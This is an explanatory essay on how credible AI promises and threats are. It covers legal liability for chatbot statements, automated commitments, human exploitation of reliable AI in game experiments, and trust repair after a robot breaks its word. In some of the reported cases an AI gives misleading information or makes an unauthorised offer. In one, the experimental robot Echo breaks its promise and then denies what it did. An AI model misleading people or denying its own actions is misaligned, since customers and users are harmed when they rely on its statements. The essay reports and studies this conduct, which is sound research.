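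It may be easier to leave the model out of the refund. The AI could negotiate the terms, and a short payment program that it can't alter could then carry them out. The buyer would need to inspect only that program and the terms in it, however opaque the AI was.

People may need practice before a visible rule changes their behavior, as players did with binding threats in the Granada hawk–dove experiment. If people respond to a visible algorithm the same way, publishing it won't persuade many first-time customers. But the rule the Granada players saw came from another person and involved only two situations and two moves. People who have to interpret real code may learn more slowly or give up.

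### Making the company answer for its AI

Liability makes it more expensive for the shop to break its promise but doesn't prevent it from doing so. A buyer needs to know whether the law treats what an AI says as if the business using it had said it.

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied within a week of asking. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

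In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88, the difference between the normal and reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

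The Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its information accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. That distinction could matter to the camera buyer, whose complaint would resemble Moffatt's if the AI invented the refund policy, but would be about a broken agreement if the shop really offered the refund and then didn't pay. Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

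Customers can also appeal to apparent authority, the legal doctrine that a business can be bound by an agent's unauthorised promise if the business led customers to think the agent had the authority to make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a chatbot's branded interface and official customer-service role can give customers good reason to rely on it.

### The law in 2026

No single international rule covers promises by AI agents, but several legal systems now treat a business as responsible for the AI it uses. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) set out the general approach in a model law, which isn't binding until a country adopts it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it or because it is written in computer code. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as the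 actions of whoever uses it for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

An optional article stops the other party from relying on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. If the AI offers the camera for $2.10, the buyer should realise that something has gone wrong. But a $15 refund on a $210 camera looks like an ordinary promotion, so the article would probably not help the shop.

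In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which applies when AI agents make mistaken purchases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Buyers too could be committed to what an AI agent agrees to, and more of them may soon send one to bargain for them. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI and is sued over harm can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the defendant can still dispute being at fault. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

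Britain's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

A German court took a similar view of false statements in June 2026. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google's AI-written search summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as the company's own statements and held it liable. The case concerned people harmed by a statement, so it gives the camera buyer only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a broken promise.

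A Chinese court reached a different result in December 2025 in a case that did involve a promise. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and objected when it gave the wrong location for a campus. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the chatbot replied that it would pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

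According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court reasoned that an AI can't make a legally binding declaration and that this one had not acted as the company's agent. The company had not programmed it to offer compensation and had displayed clear warnings about errors. The court also thought that Liang could not reasonably treat the offer as the company's commitment, given how unpredictable such systems are.

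The facts explain some of the contrast with Moffatt's case. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares, and Moffatt bought tickets because of the answer. Liang's chatbot was a general assistant that offered a bet on its own accuracy, and the court found that he suffered no actual harm. The camera buyer's case looks more like Moffatt's, since the refund is part of the price and the AI works for the seller. But the two decision-makers also disagreed about whether it is reasonable to rely on AI, so a buyer can't assume every court would agree.

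Some disputes over a chatbot's offer never reach a court. Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his car back to BMW Toronto, and "Quinn" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79. According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, a salesperson then withdrew the offer and explained that Quinn was a chatbot, which Giacomelli had not known. The chatbot had mistakenly offered him the amount he owed on the car. The dealership restored the offer after CBC News got in touch, and the possibility of bad publicity may have influenced that decision as much as the law did.

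### What a liable company adds

A buyer who can hold the shop to the AI's words has less need to judge the AI. Let *v* be the chance that the refund arrives without a dispute, and *e* the chance that the buyer can recover the money if it doesn't. Then

*p* = *v* + (1 − *v*)*e*.

The buyer needed *p* to be above two thirds. If *v* is 50%, the promise isn't credible enough by itself. With a 40% chance of recovering an unpaid refund, *p* rises to 70% and the purchase becomes worthwhile. This assumes that recovering the money takes no effort or expense, which is unrealistic for a $15 refund. A buyer who would have to spend an evening filling in forms may sensibly treat *e* as zero.

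Customers' reluctance to complain can also make it profitable for the shop to withhold refunds. Suppose a shop that loses a claim has to pay the $15 refund plus $125 in fees. If a fraction *s* of unpaid customers make successful claims, withholding a refund saves the shop $15 and costs it $140 × *s* on average. The shop therefore comes out ahead unless *s* is more than about 11%. For small sums, the shop probably has more to fear from a regulator or bad reviews than from individual claims.

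Liability also makes the AI's apparent sincerity matter less to the buyer than the shop's legal identity, where it is based and whether it can pay. A record of the conversation matters too, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot. The buyer can rely on the software and trust, or at least sue, the people behind it, which fits the distinction some philosophers draw between trust and reliance.

A buyer can use court rulings to judge how much credibility a promise deserves, but the rulings don't show how much people believe it. Moffatt and Liang both acted on a chatbot's statement before the law was settled where they lived, so liability may have had little to do with their decisions. An experiment could offer participants the same AI promise with and without a legal guarantee, and ask for their estimate of *p* as well as their choice.

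Liability also adds much less credibility to threats than to promises. If the AI says it will end the negotiation and then sells at a discount, the buyer has no complaint, so nobody will sue. To bind itself legally to a threat, the shop would have to promise a third party that it would pay a penalty if it gave in, as Schelling's house buyer does with his $5,000 bet.

### Mistakes and extortion

A device that stops its maker from backing out also stops the maker from correcting an error. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass the warning on. If the system had launched automatically, no one would have been able to make that judgment. Even a 1% chance of a false launch each year would add up to a 26% chance of at least one over 30 years.

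Keeping a person involved doesn't necessarily solve this, because automation bias could lead the next officer to accept the computer's warning. Speed also makes errors harder to correct. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike can't be reversed. An enemy or a terrorist group might also hack the system and cause the launch its owner had only threatened.

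An override would reduce these dangers but make a commitment less credible, though how much less is uncertain. In the second British sample, the description no longer ruled out human intervention, and people still found the automated threat more credible than the ordinary one. That suggests a commitment can gain some credibility without being completely irreversible, although Schwartz and Horowitz did not tell anyone that an override existed. The stakes in the camera refund are low enough to allow one. A payment company could hold the $15 and give both sides a few days to report an error before releasing it.

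A commitment device also works as well for an unfair demand as for a fair one, because (*p* − *q*)*H* doesn't depend on whether the person making the threat has a right to what they want. In the Estonian scenario, automating the threat helped the invader, and it did not significantly increase support for military spending in the first sample. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may be because any nuclear threat had already alarmed people about as much as it could. If so, an aggressor would face little extra political backlash for automating its threat.

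*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites work showing that letting one program simulate another helps when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but can also leave players worse off by making new threats possible. A program that predicts how its target will respond can identify which threats will succeed. If it can also prove that it will carry out a threat, the target can no longer refuse in the hope that the threat is a bluff.

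The extorter also takes a risk by binding itself to a threat. Suppose the camera shop, which makes $60 on each sale at $210, programs its AI to demand an extra $20 and to end the negotiation with anyone who refuses. The shop gains $20 from each customer who pays and loses $60 on each one who refuses, so the policy raises its profit only if more than three quarters of them pay. Enough customers could refuse out of resentment to make the shop lose money, but it would learn this only after the program had turned them away.

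## How people treat an AI they believe will keep its word

Suppose the camera shop's AI also promises a full refund on any camera returned within 30 days, no questions asked. One customer buys a camera without worrying. Another buys one, takes it on holiday and then returns it for the refund. Both are sure that the shop will keep its word, so *p* can't explain the difference between them. Researchers have seen both reactions to reliable AI partners. How people react depends a lot on whether they gain more by relying on the AI or by taking advantage of it, and on what the AI can do afterwards.

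### Expecting cooperation without returning it

If people cooperate less with a machine than with a person, they may be protecting themselves because they expect it to be selfish, or they may expect it to cooperate and feel little need to do the same. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tried to separate these explanations in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people in the United States. Each participant played one game once, without messages, against either a person or an AI. In the first four experiments, the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position, and the researchers told participants that it was being developed to reason much as people do.

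In the trust game, the first player could stop at once, which gave both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. Each point was worth two cents. The other games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. In chicken, each player wants the other to yield, but both get nothing if neither does.

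| | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

The second players' choices in the trust game are the best evidence that distrust is not why people cooperate less with an AI. They chose after their partner had cooperated, so they had nothing to fear from it. Three quarters of them shared when the partner was a person, but only a third did when it was an AI. The first players, who did have something to fear, trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person.

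In Chicken, participants yielded less often to the AI than to a person. Distrust of the AI should have had the opposite effect, because people who expected it to push on would have earned more by yielding. Two players who both yield get 70 points each. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100, and if neither yields, both get nothing. Pushing on therefore has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that the other player will yield is above 40%. Even among participants who predicted that their partner would yield, 73% yielded to a person and 57% to the AI.

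The stag hunt helps test whether people just like to beat a machine, because a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead but gets 50 points instead of 100. Most participants weren't willing to give up 50 points to finish ahead, and Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference between cooperation with the AI and with a person.

Distrust may still play a small part. The drop in the stag hunt, from 86% to 80%, is the same size as the one Dvorak and colleagues found with ChatGPT in a much larger experiment. With about 100 people in each group, Karpus and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Participants in the stag hunt who predicted cooperation were also less confident about it when their partner was an AI. But this extra doubt can't explain what the second players did in the trust game.

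Those second players may have had no kindness to repay, since a first player who expects them to share will cooperate out of self-interest. In the ninth experiment, Karpus and colleagues therefore had participants first decide whether to give their partner a chance to be kind. The partner could then take a risk that would help the participant but could not earn the partner anything extra. Finally, the participant chose whether to split $2 equally with the partner or keep it all. Of those playing with an AI, 91% gave it the chance to be kind, compared with 86% of those playing with a person. Once the partner had been kind, 43% shared with a person and 22% with the AI. Only about 50 people in each group reached this last choice, so the last two percentages are rough.

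In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and told others nothing about how it reasoned. Participants still exploited the AI in the trust game. In chicken, they cooperated more than in the earlier experiments, which the researchers attribute partly to people being less inclined to exploit the AI and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

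None of these AIs promised anything, so participants' expectations came from their general ideas about AI. A believable promise would raise *p*, and in chicken a higher *p* makes pushing on more attractive. Karpus and colleagues warn that if companies and legislators tell everyone that AI will always be benevolent, more people may decide to exploit it.

### Less guilt towards machines

A second player who keeps everything in the trust game gains 30 points, or 60 cents. Many people evidently think that cheating a person isn't worth 60 cents, perhaps because they would feel bad afterwards. When Karpus and colleagues asked people how they felt after exploiting a kind partner, those who had exploited an AI reported much less guilt than those who had exploited a person. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had already reached the same conclusion in *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*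 (2016).

These answers don't prove that a lack of guilt caused the exploitation, because people gave them after they had made their choice and seen the result. Someone who has just kept the money may play down any discomfort. The people who would have felt worst about cheating another person probably didn't do it, so the answers may also understate how much guilt people normally feel towards each other.

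Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people may not see a machine's cooperation as a favour. A person who cooperates has weighed their own interests against shared ones and given something up. If an AI only does what its makers built it to do, it has given up nothing for people to reciprocate. The same reasoning could apply to promises. A customer might feel some obligation to a salesperson who keeps an inconvenient promise but none to a program that pays out on schedule, even though the customer trusts the program more.

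The researchers doubt that people simply treat the AI as an outsider. In the same kinds of games, people cooperate less with members of other groups mainly because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants here didn't expect less from the AI.

How much people exploit an AI also seems to depend on where they live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and the earlier American participants played the same trust game and Prisoner's Dilemma.

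| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Second players who shared with a person | 66% | 75% |
| Second players who shared with the AI | 56% | 34% |
| Cooperated with a person in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 49% |
| Cooperated with the AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 36% |
| Average guilt after exploiting the AI, from 0 to 6 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Japanese second players shared with the AI ten percentage points less often than with a person. The researchers conclude that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan, but this gap could be real even though it wasn't statistically significant. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

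The Japanese participants took part in mid-2021, after the first American ones, so the pandemic could have affected the comparison. It probably doesn't explain the trust game result, since Americans who played that game during the pandemic still exploited the AI. A common cultural explanation is that Japanese traditions hold that objects can have souls, although some surveys have found that people in Japan view robots less positively than people in Western countries. Whatever the cause, people don't exploit a reliable AI to the same extent everywhere.

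### Why people cooperated with GPT-5.2

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, many participants who could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round appeared to cooperate with it unconditionally rather than exploit it. To estimate which strategies people were using, the researchers assumed that each participant followed one of six strategies and sometimes made mistakes, then calculated which mix of strategies would make the observed choices most likely.

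| Estimated strategy, with chat before every round | Playing with GPT-5.2 | Playing with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 40% | 15% |
| Copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat) | 0% | 40% |
| Answer a defection by defecting for good | 12% | 28% |
| Answer a defection by defecting twice | 21% | 5% |
| Repeat a choice that worked well, otherwise switch | 21% | 8% |
| Always defect | 6% | 5% |

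These numbers suggest that people guard against cheating by another person but not by an AI that keeps its word, though people cooperated so much that it is hard to tell which strategies they used. Players using any strategy in the table except the last cooperate until somebody defects, so their choices before then don't show which of these strategies they are using. Only rounds after a defection help to tell these strategies apart, and such rounds made up 16% of those played with the AI and 29% of those played with a person.

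Unconditional cooperation was an estimated 25 or so percentage points more common with the AI, but that figure is very uncertain. The plausible range runs from 1 point lower to 52 points higher, and the result just misses statistical significance. The evidence that tit-for-tat disappeared is stronger, but more than half of the participants who played with the AI still fall under strategies that respond in some way to a defection.

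Another reason to doubt the label "always cooperate" is that when cooperation with the AI broke down in this group, the participant had nearly always defected first. A participant might defect once, see the AI defect in return, and go back to cooperating while the AI is still punishing them. Tit-for-tat would have answered the AI's defection with another, so this sequence fits "always cooperate" better, as long as the first defection counts as a mistake. But the participant may have defected on purpose and gone back to cooperating after learning that the AI would punish defection. The method can't distinguish this participant from one who trusted the AI.

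The estimates also differed a lot between groups that faced the same AI. Among people who talked with it only once before each game, an estimated 14% always cooperated and 56% would have responded to a defection by defecting for good. Yet people who talked with it before every round cooperated at almost the same rate. Talking before every round may have made people more lenient, or the estimates may differ because so few rounds were informative. If believing the AI were enough to make people cooperate unconditionally, more than 14% of the one-conversation group should have done so.

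These results can be reconciled with those of Karpus and colleagues because participants had different incentives to defect. In Karpus's study, the second player could take the extra 30 points and leave. A participant who defected against GPT-5.2 stood to lose more in later rounds than they gained at once, so even a selfish person who believed its promise and its threat would cooperate. Karpus's participants who cooperated with an AI were also more likely to say that cooperating served their own interests, while those who cooperated with a person more often mentioned mutual benefit. So people may have cooperated with GPT-5.2 without feeling any more goodwill towards it than Karpus's participants felt towards their AI.

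Repetition and punishment weren't enough by themselves to sustain cooperation. Many of the participants who couldn't chat with GPT-5.2 seem to have always defected, even though it retaliated. Anwar and Georgalos see this as the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues described, although these participants would have earned more from lasting cooperation.

Conversation is not enough either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people took advantage of the cooperative GPT-4 persona despite its messages, and there was no later round in which it could retaliate against them. An experiment that kept the AI the same and varied repetition, messages and punishment separately could show how much each contributes.

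It may also matter that GPT-5.2 could reward people as well as punish them. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues studied nearly 2,000 people in a repeated public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. Allowing only rewards or only punishments increased cooperation with partners believed to be machines, but left it below cooperation with partners believed to be human. Allowing both eliminated the difference. A camera shop with a generous returns policy could use the same combination by giving most customers quick refunds and closing the accounts of those who return every camera.

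### Choosing between an AI and a person

In a trust game, the first player only decides whether to rely on the second and can't take advantage of them, so a reliable partner is a better one. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 975 people from Britain and the United States played a version of this game where AI and human players compete to be trusted.

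Each round, a player called the selector received 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could ask them both one question, read their replies, and then either give the 10 points to one of them or keep them. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Selectors met different candidates from round to round and couldn't recognise them, so they could learn how bots or people tended to behave but not how a particular candidate did. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were given the rules but no instructions on how to play.

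In the first study, the bots returned 19 points on average, while people in the same groups returned 11. The bots also kept closer to their promises. In groups without bots, candidates made a promise in 60% of their replies and often returned less than they had promised. Selectors believed these promises at first but learned to discount them.

| | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
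| First study, no labels | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Second study, bots labelled, first two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second study, bots labelled, last five rounds | 54% | 39% | 7% |

When the bots had no labels, selectors didn't learn to prefer them. They expected about 14 points from bots and 13 from people, which was far too low for bots and slightly too high for people. The bots' replies averaged about 120 characters and people's averaged 48, so always choosing the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds where one was available. Selectors picked a bot in only 63% of those rounds, even in the second half of the game. Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to selectors' expectations and concluded that selectors were mixing up the two kinds of candidate, so that a generous bot raised their opinion of people and a selfish person lowered their opinion of bots.

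Labels at first made selectors less likely to choose bots, and later more likely. In the first two rounds, selectors chose people more often even though they expected slightly more points from the bots. This preference cost them money, whereas the exploitation in Karpus's experiments was profitable. The preference reversed as selectors saw the results. They also came to believe, largely correctly, that bots would return what they promised and that people would return less. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, an earlier account of the first two studies by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, reports that selectors still underestimated the bots by nearly 2 points in the last round. But they lost less by choosing badly, about 2.7 points a round compared with 3.9 for selectors who saw no labels.

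This result is more hopeful for disclosure than that of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who found that fifty rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't remove the bias against supposed bots. The results may differ because someone who learns that a machine is cooperative can use that knowledge to cheat it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the selectors could only use it to pick a better partner.

In a third study, which ran for 18 rounds, labels again put the bots at a disadvantage early on and an advantage later. Without labels, selectors also came to choose bots more often than people, 50% of the time against 41% in the second half, but they became more likely to keep their points instead of investing them. Those with the least accurate expectations were the most likely to stop investing.

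The people competing with the bots did little to win selectors back. In the second study, where bots were labelled, these people returned fewer points as the game went on, which offset the earnings they lost by being chosen less often. In the longer game, their earnings fell. One person could do little about this by being generous, because selectors saw only that a candidate was human and judged them by what other humans had done.

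The GPT-4o bots were generous as well as honest. They returned nearly two thirds of what they received, though nothing required them to, and five other leading models behaved similarly when Jiang and colleagues gave them the same instructions. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would prefer an AI that promises little but keeps every promise. A shop's AI is more likely to be like that, because the shop decides what it may offer.

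### Cars that always yield

A self-driving car makes a kind of promise to everyone on the street, namely that it will stop for them. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to work out what pedestrians might do if they believe it. He treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. The payoffs below are only an illustration, with the pedestrian's first in each cell:

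| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Let *d* be the chance that the car fails to stop for someone who steps out. The pedestrian's average payoff is (1 − *d*) − 1,000*d* for stepping out and 0 for waiting, so stepping out is better only if *d* is below about 0.1%. A sensible pedestrian would therefore wait if human drivers fail to stop once in 500 times, but could step out if an automated car fails once in 100,000 times.

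Human drivers have an advantage over automated cars when dealing with pedestrians, even if they threaten nobody. As The Register (2016) summarised the argument, pedestrians know that a human driver may run them over, and they either know that automated cars will give way or will soon find out. A car that is certain to keep its promise to stop cannot credibly threaten to keep going. Liability strengthens the promise and so weakens the car's position further. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* (Maclean's) reports that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to build a car that stops.

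The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self-driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that pedestrians who can't tell which cars are automated may keep waiting while automated and human-driven cars share the road. In the example, suppose a fraction *s* of cars are automated and practically never fail to stop, while human drivers fail to stop once in 500 times. A pedestrian who can't tell them apart faces a risk of 0.2% × (1 − *s*), which falls below the 0.1% threshold once more than half of the cars are automated. People would then step out in front of human drivers too, even though each of those drivers would be as dangerous as before. They might do so even sooner if they mixed up the two kinds of driver as Jiang's selectors mixed up the two kinds of candidate.

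Other drivers may also be tempted to take advantage of a self-driving car. Karpus and colleagues describe two cars meeting where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. They can pass each other safely if both slow down, but a driver who expects the other car to slow down may prefer to push through. A self-driving car can't give that driver an angry look. Pushing through would delay any passengers in the self-driving car, but that may not deter the driver. Dvorak and colleagues' participants cooperated less with ChatGPT even though a person received its winnings.

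Millard-Ball's result is a prediction from a model, and real pedestrians may hold back out of politeness, habit or fear of a software fault. If they don't, an operator could make stepping out less rewarding, since it can't solve the problem by letting its cars hit someone occasionally. For example, if a car stops safely but then creeps forward, stepping out might save the pedestrian no time. A city could also fine people who step out unlawfully. If the fine hurts as much as losing 50 points in the example, and one offender in 20 has to pay it, a pedestrian who steps out loses 2.5 points on average and gains 1. Like GPT-5.2's retaliation, such a penalty works because it is fairly small and believable.

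A city may not want to discourage these pedestrians, though. UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, reports his view that cautious cars could help turn urban neighbourhoods over to people on foot. The same caution would slow the cars in city traffic and could make people less willing to buy or ride in them.

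## What people do after an AI breaks a promise

Suppose a month has passed and the camera buyer's $15 refund hasn't arrived. The shop's payment software may have failed, which trust researchers call a competence violation, or the shop may have chosen to keep the money, which they call an integrity violation. The buyer is $15 short either way, but the cause should affect whether they believe the shop next time.

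### Why the cause matters

People usually learn more about someone's integrity than their competence from one bad act, because capable people often make mistakes but honest people rarely cheat. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) gives the examples of a mathematician who makes a slip in addition, which nobody holds against them, and a student who is remembered for cheating in one exam. People usually learn more about competence from a good act, because solving a hard problem shows skill, whereas someone who cheats can still take most exams honestly.

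An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the buyer is 80% sure that the shop is honest, and thinks that an honest shop deliberately withholds 1% of refunds and a dishonest one withholds half. If the buyer learns that the shop kept the money on purpose, the chance that it is honest falls from 80% to about 7% (0.008/(0.008 + 0.1)), and the chance that it will pay the next refund falls from 89% to 54%.

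Now suppose the buyer learns that the software failed. Before the failure, they were 80% sure it was good, and they think good software fails 10% of the time and bad software 50% of the time. The chance that the software is good falls to 44%, and the chance that the next refund arrives falls from 82% to 68%. The original camera deal was worth taking if *p* was above two thirds, so this buyer should accept the same deal after a fault but not after a deliberate breach.

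In practice the buyer may not know the cause, and the machine's manner may influence their guess. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 young men talked and made joint decisions with a humanoid robot that sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. The robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others.

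Errors reduced people's trust in both the lively robot and the motionless one. But when the lively robot made a mistake, two brain regions that help people notice broken norms and work out intentions became more active and more closely coordinated. The researchers didn't see this coordination in people who met the motionless robot. They conclude that people judge a lively robot's error as a social offence and a motionless robot's error as a malfunction.

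These errors weren't broken promises, and brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone thinks. But if the conclusion also holds for chat software, the friendly manner that makes a shop's AI easier to believe could make a missing refund seem more like cheating.

### A robot that breaks its word

Sebo and colleagues had 82 people play ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players scored points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally one player got a power-up, which could either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent for 15 seconds. Blasting earned participants about 90 points on average and immobilising about 58, so immobilising was mainly a way to annoy the opponent.

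Before round 3, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant, but it did so during the round. About half the participants then heard "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", which suggested a mistake, and the others heard "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied pushing the button. Participants received their first power-up in round 4.

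| Echo's first reaction | After the round | Participants who immobilised Echo in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed the wrong button | Apology | 14% |
| Blamed the wrong button | Denial | 29% |
| Celebrated | Apology | 30% |
| Celebrated | Denial | 60% |

Retaliation was about twice as common after a celebration as after a supposed mistake, and about twice as common after a denial as after an apology. Each group had only 20 or 21 people, so the 60% is 12 people. The difference between the 60% and the 30% was just short of statistical significance.

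Every participant heard either an apology or a denial, so we can't tell whether apologies calmed people down or denials made them angrier. The denials were also odd, because Echo had just talked about what it had done. Sebo and colleagues doubt that this contradiction explains the retaliation, since participants who heard a denial were no more likely overall to say that Echo had lied. Still, a more plausible denial might have provoked less anger.

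The difference between the celebration and the supposed mistake soon disappeared. Participants received two more power-ups, in rounds 6 and 9. The reported averages imply that those who had heard the celebration used about 19% of these against Echo, compared with about 21% for those who had been told it hit the wrong button. Twelve participants retaliated at the first opportunity and never again, perhaps because some felt they had got even, while 11 retaliated every time. Echo had also used a power-up harmlessly in round 8, which may have reassured people by round 9.

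Participants rated their trust in Echo from 1 to 7 after the game. The average was 3.5 when Echo had blamed the button and apologised, and 2.7 when it had blamed the button and then denied pushing it. People retaliated most when Echo celebrated and then denied everything, but their trust ratings weren't significantly different from those of the other groups. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people retaliated in the heat of the moment and had calmed down by the time they answered the questionnaire. A company that waited a week after a broken promise to survey its customers could miss much of their reaction.

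Some participants had answered Echo's promise with one of their own, such as "ok, I won't immobilize you either". In the questionnaire, 20 of the 82 participants agreed that they had made such a promise. Eighteen of them (90%) never immobilised Echo, compared with 32 of the other 62 (52%). This is surprising, because Echo had broken its own promise and people tend to feel less guilty about exploiting a machine than a person.

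However, the participants chose whether to promise, so this is only a correlation. Sebo and colleagues suggest that some people are naturally trusting, which would make them more likely to promise, keep their word and forgive. Those who said they had promised did rate Echo as more trustworthy. Participants were also asked whether they had promised only after the game, when anyone who had immobilised Echo had a reason to deny promising not to. Asking a randomly chosen half of the participants to make the promise aloud would show whether the promise itself restrains people.

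### Repeated failures

In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert had 100 people work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes, and the participant checked their serial numbers. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. Depending on the group, the robot responded to each error by apologising, denying the mistake, explaining that the serial number was wrong, promising to "do better next time and get the right box", or saying nothing. How well the replies worked depended on how participants had felt about working with robots beforehand, especially when the reply was a promise.

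*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) compared the same four kinds of reply. According to the University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!*, 240 people took part and the robot again made three mistakes. No reply fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials did worst. Apologies, explanations and promises restored the belief that the robot meant well, but not people's views of its ability or integrity.

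Robert says this supports the adage "three strikes and you're out". But *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, so the experiment can't show whether people would have forgiven two mistakes. Full recovery of trust may also be the wrong goal, because a robot that fetches three wrong boxes out of ten is less able than people first assumed, and apologizing doesn't help it read serial numbers more accurately.

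When a robot promises to do better, it makes a new commitment that a worker can check over the next few boxes. Suppose the worker thinks there is a 50% chance that the promise reflects a real repair. A repaired robot would have a 10% chance of making another error in the next three boxes, and an unrepaired one would have an 80% chance. If the robot makes another error, the chance of a real repair falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4), or 11%. If it repeats the promise and makes another error in the three boxes after that, the chance falls below 2%, unless the worker has some reason to think the second promise is different.

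Experiments suggest that promising to improve after a failure can backfire. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues studied a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its actions. According to Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, they found that trust fell further when the robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had said nothing. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a promise restored more trust than an explanation did. The robot's best reply may therefore depend on whether it can avoid the next failure. For example, a shop that doesn't know why its refunds are late would do better to say so than to promise that the next one will be on time.

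In a larger version of the warehouse experiment, researchers first asked 400 people how much they thought the robot could have experiences such as fear or pain, and how much it could plan and act on intentions. Apologies and denials worked better on people who thought it could have experiences, but promises didn't clearly do so. More surprisingly, believing the robot could act on intentions made no detectable difference to how well any of the replies worked, even though a promise is a statement of intention.

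People who think a robot has feelings may find its apology more sincere. But the researchers only measured these beliefs and did not change them, so these people may also have been more forgiving for other reasons. The finding does not show that a shop could repair a broken promise just by giving its AI more personality.

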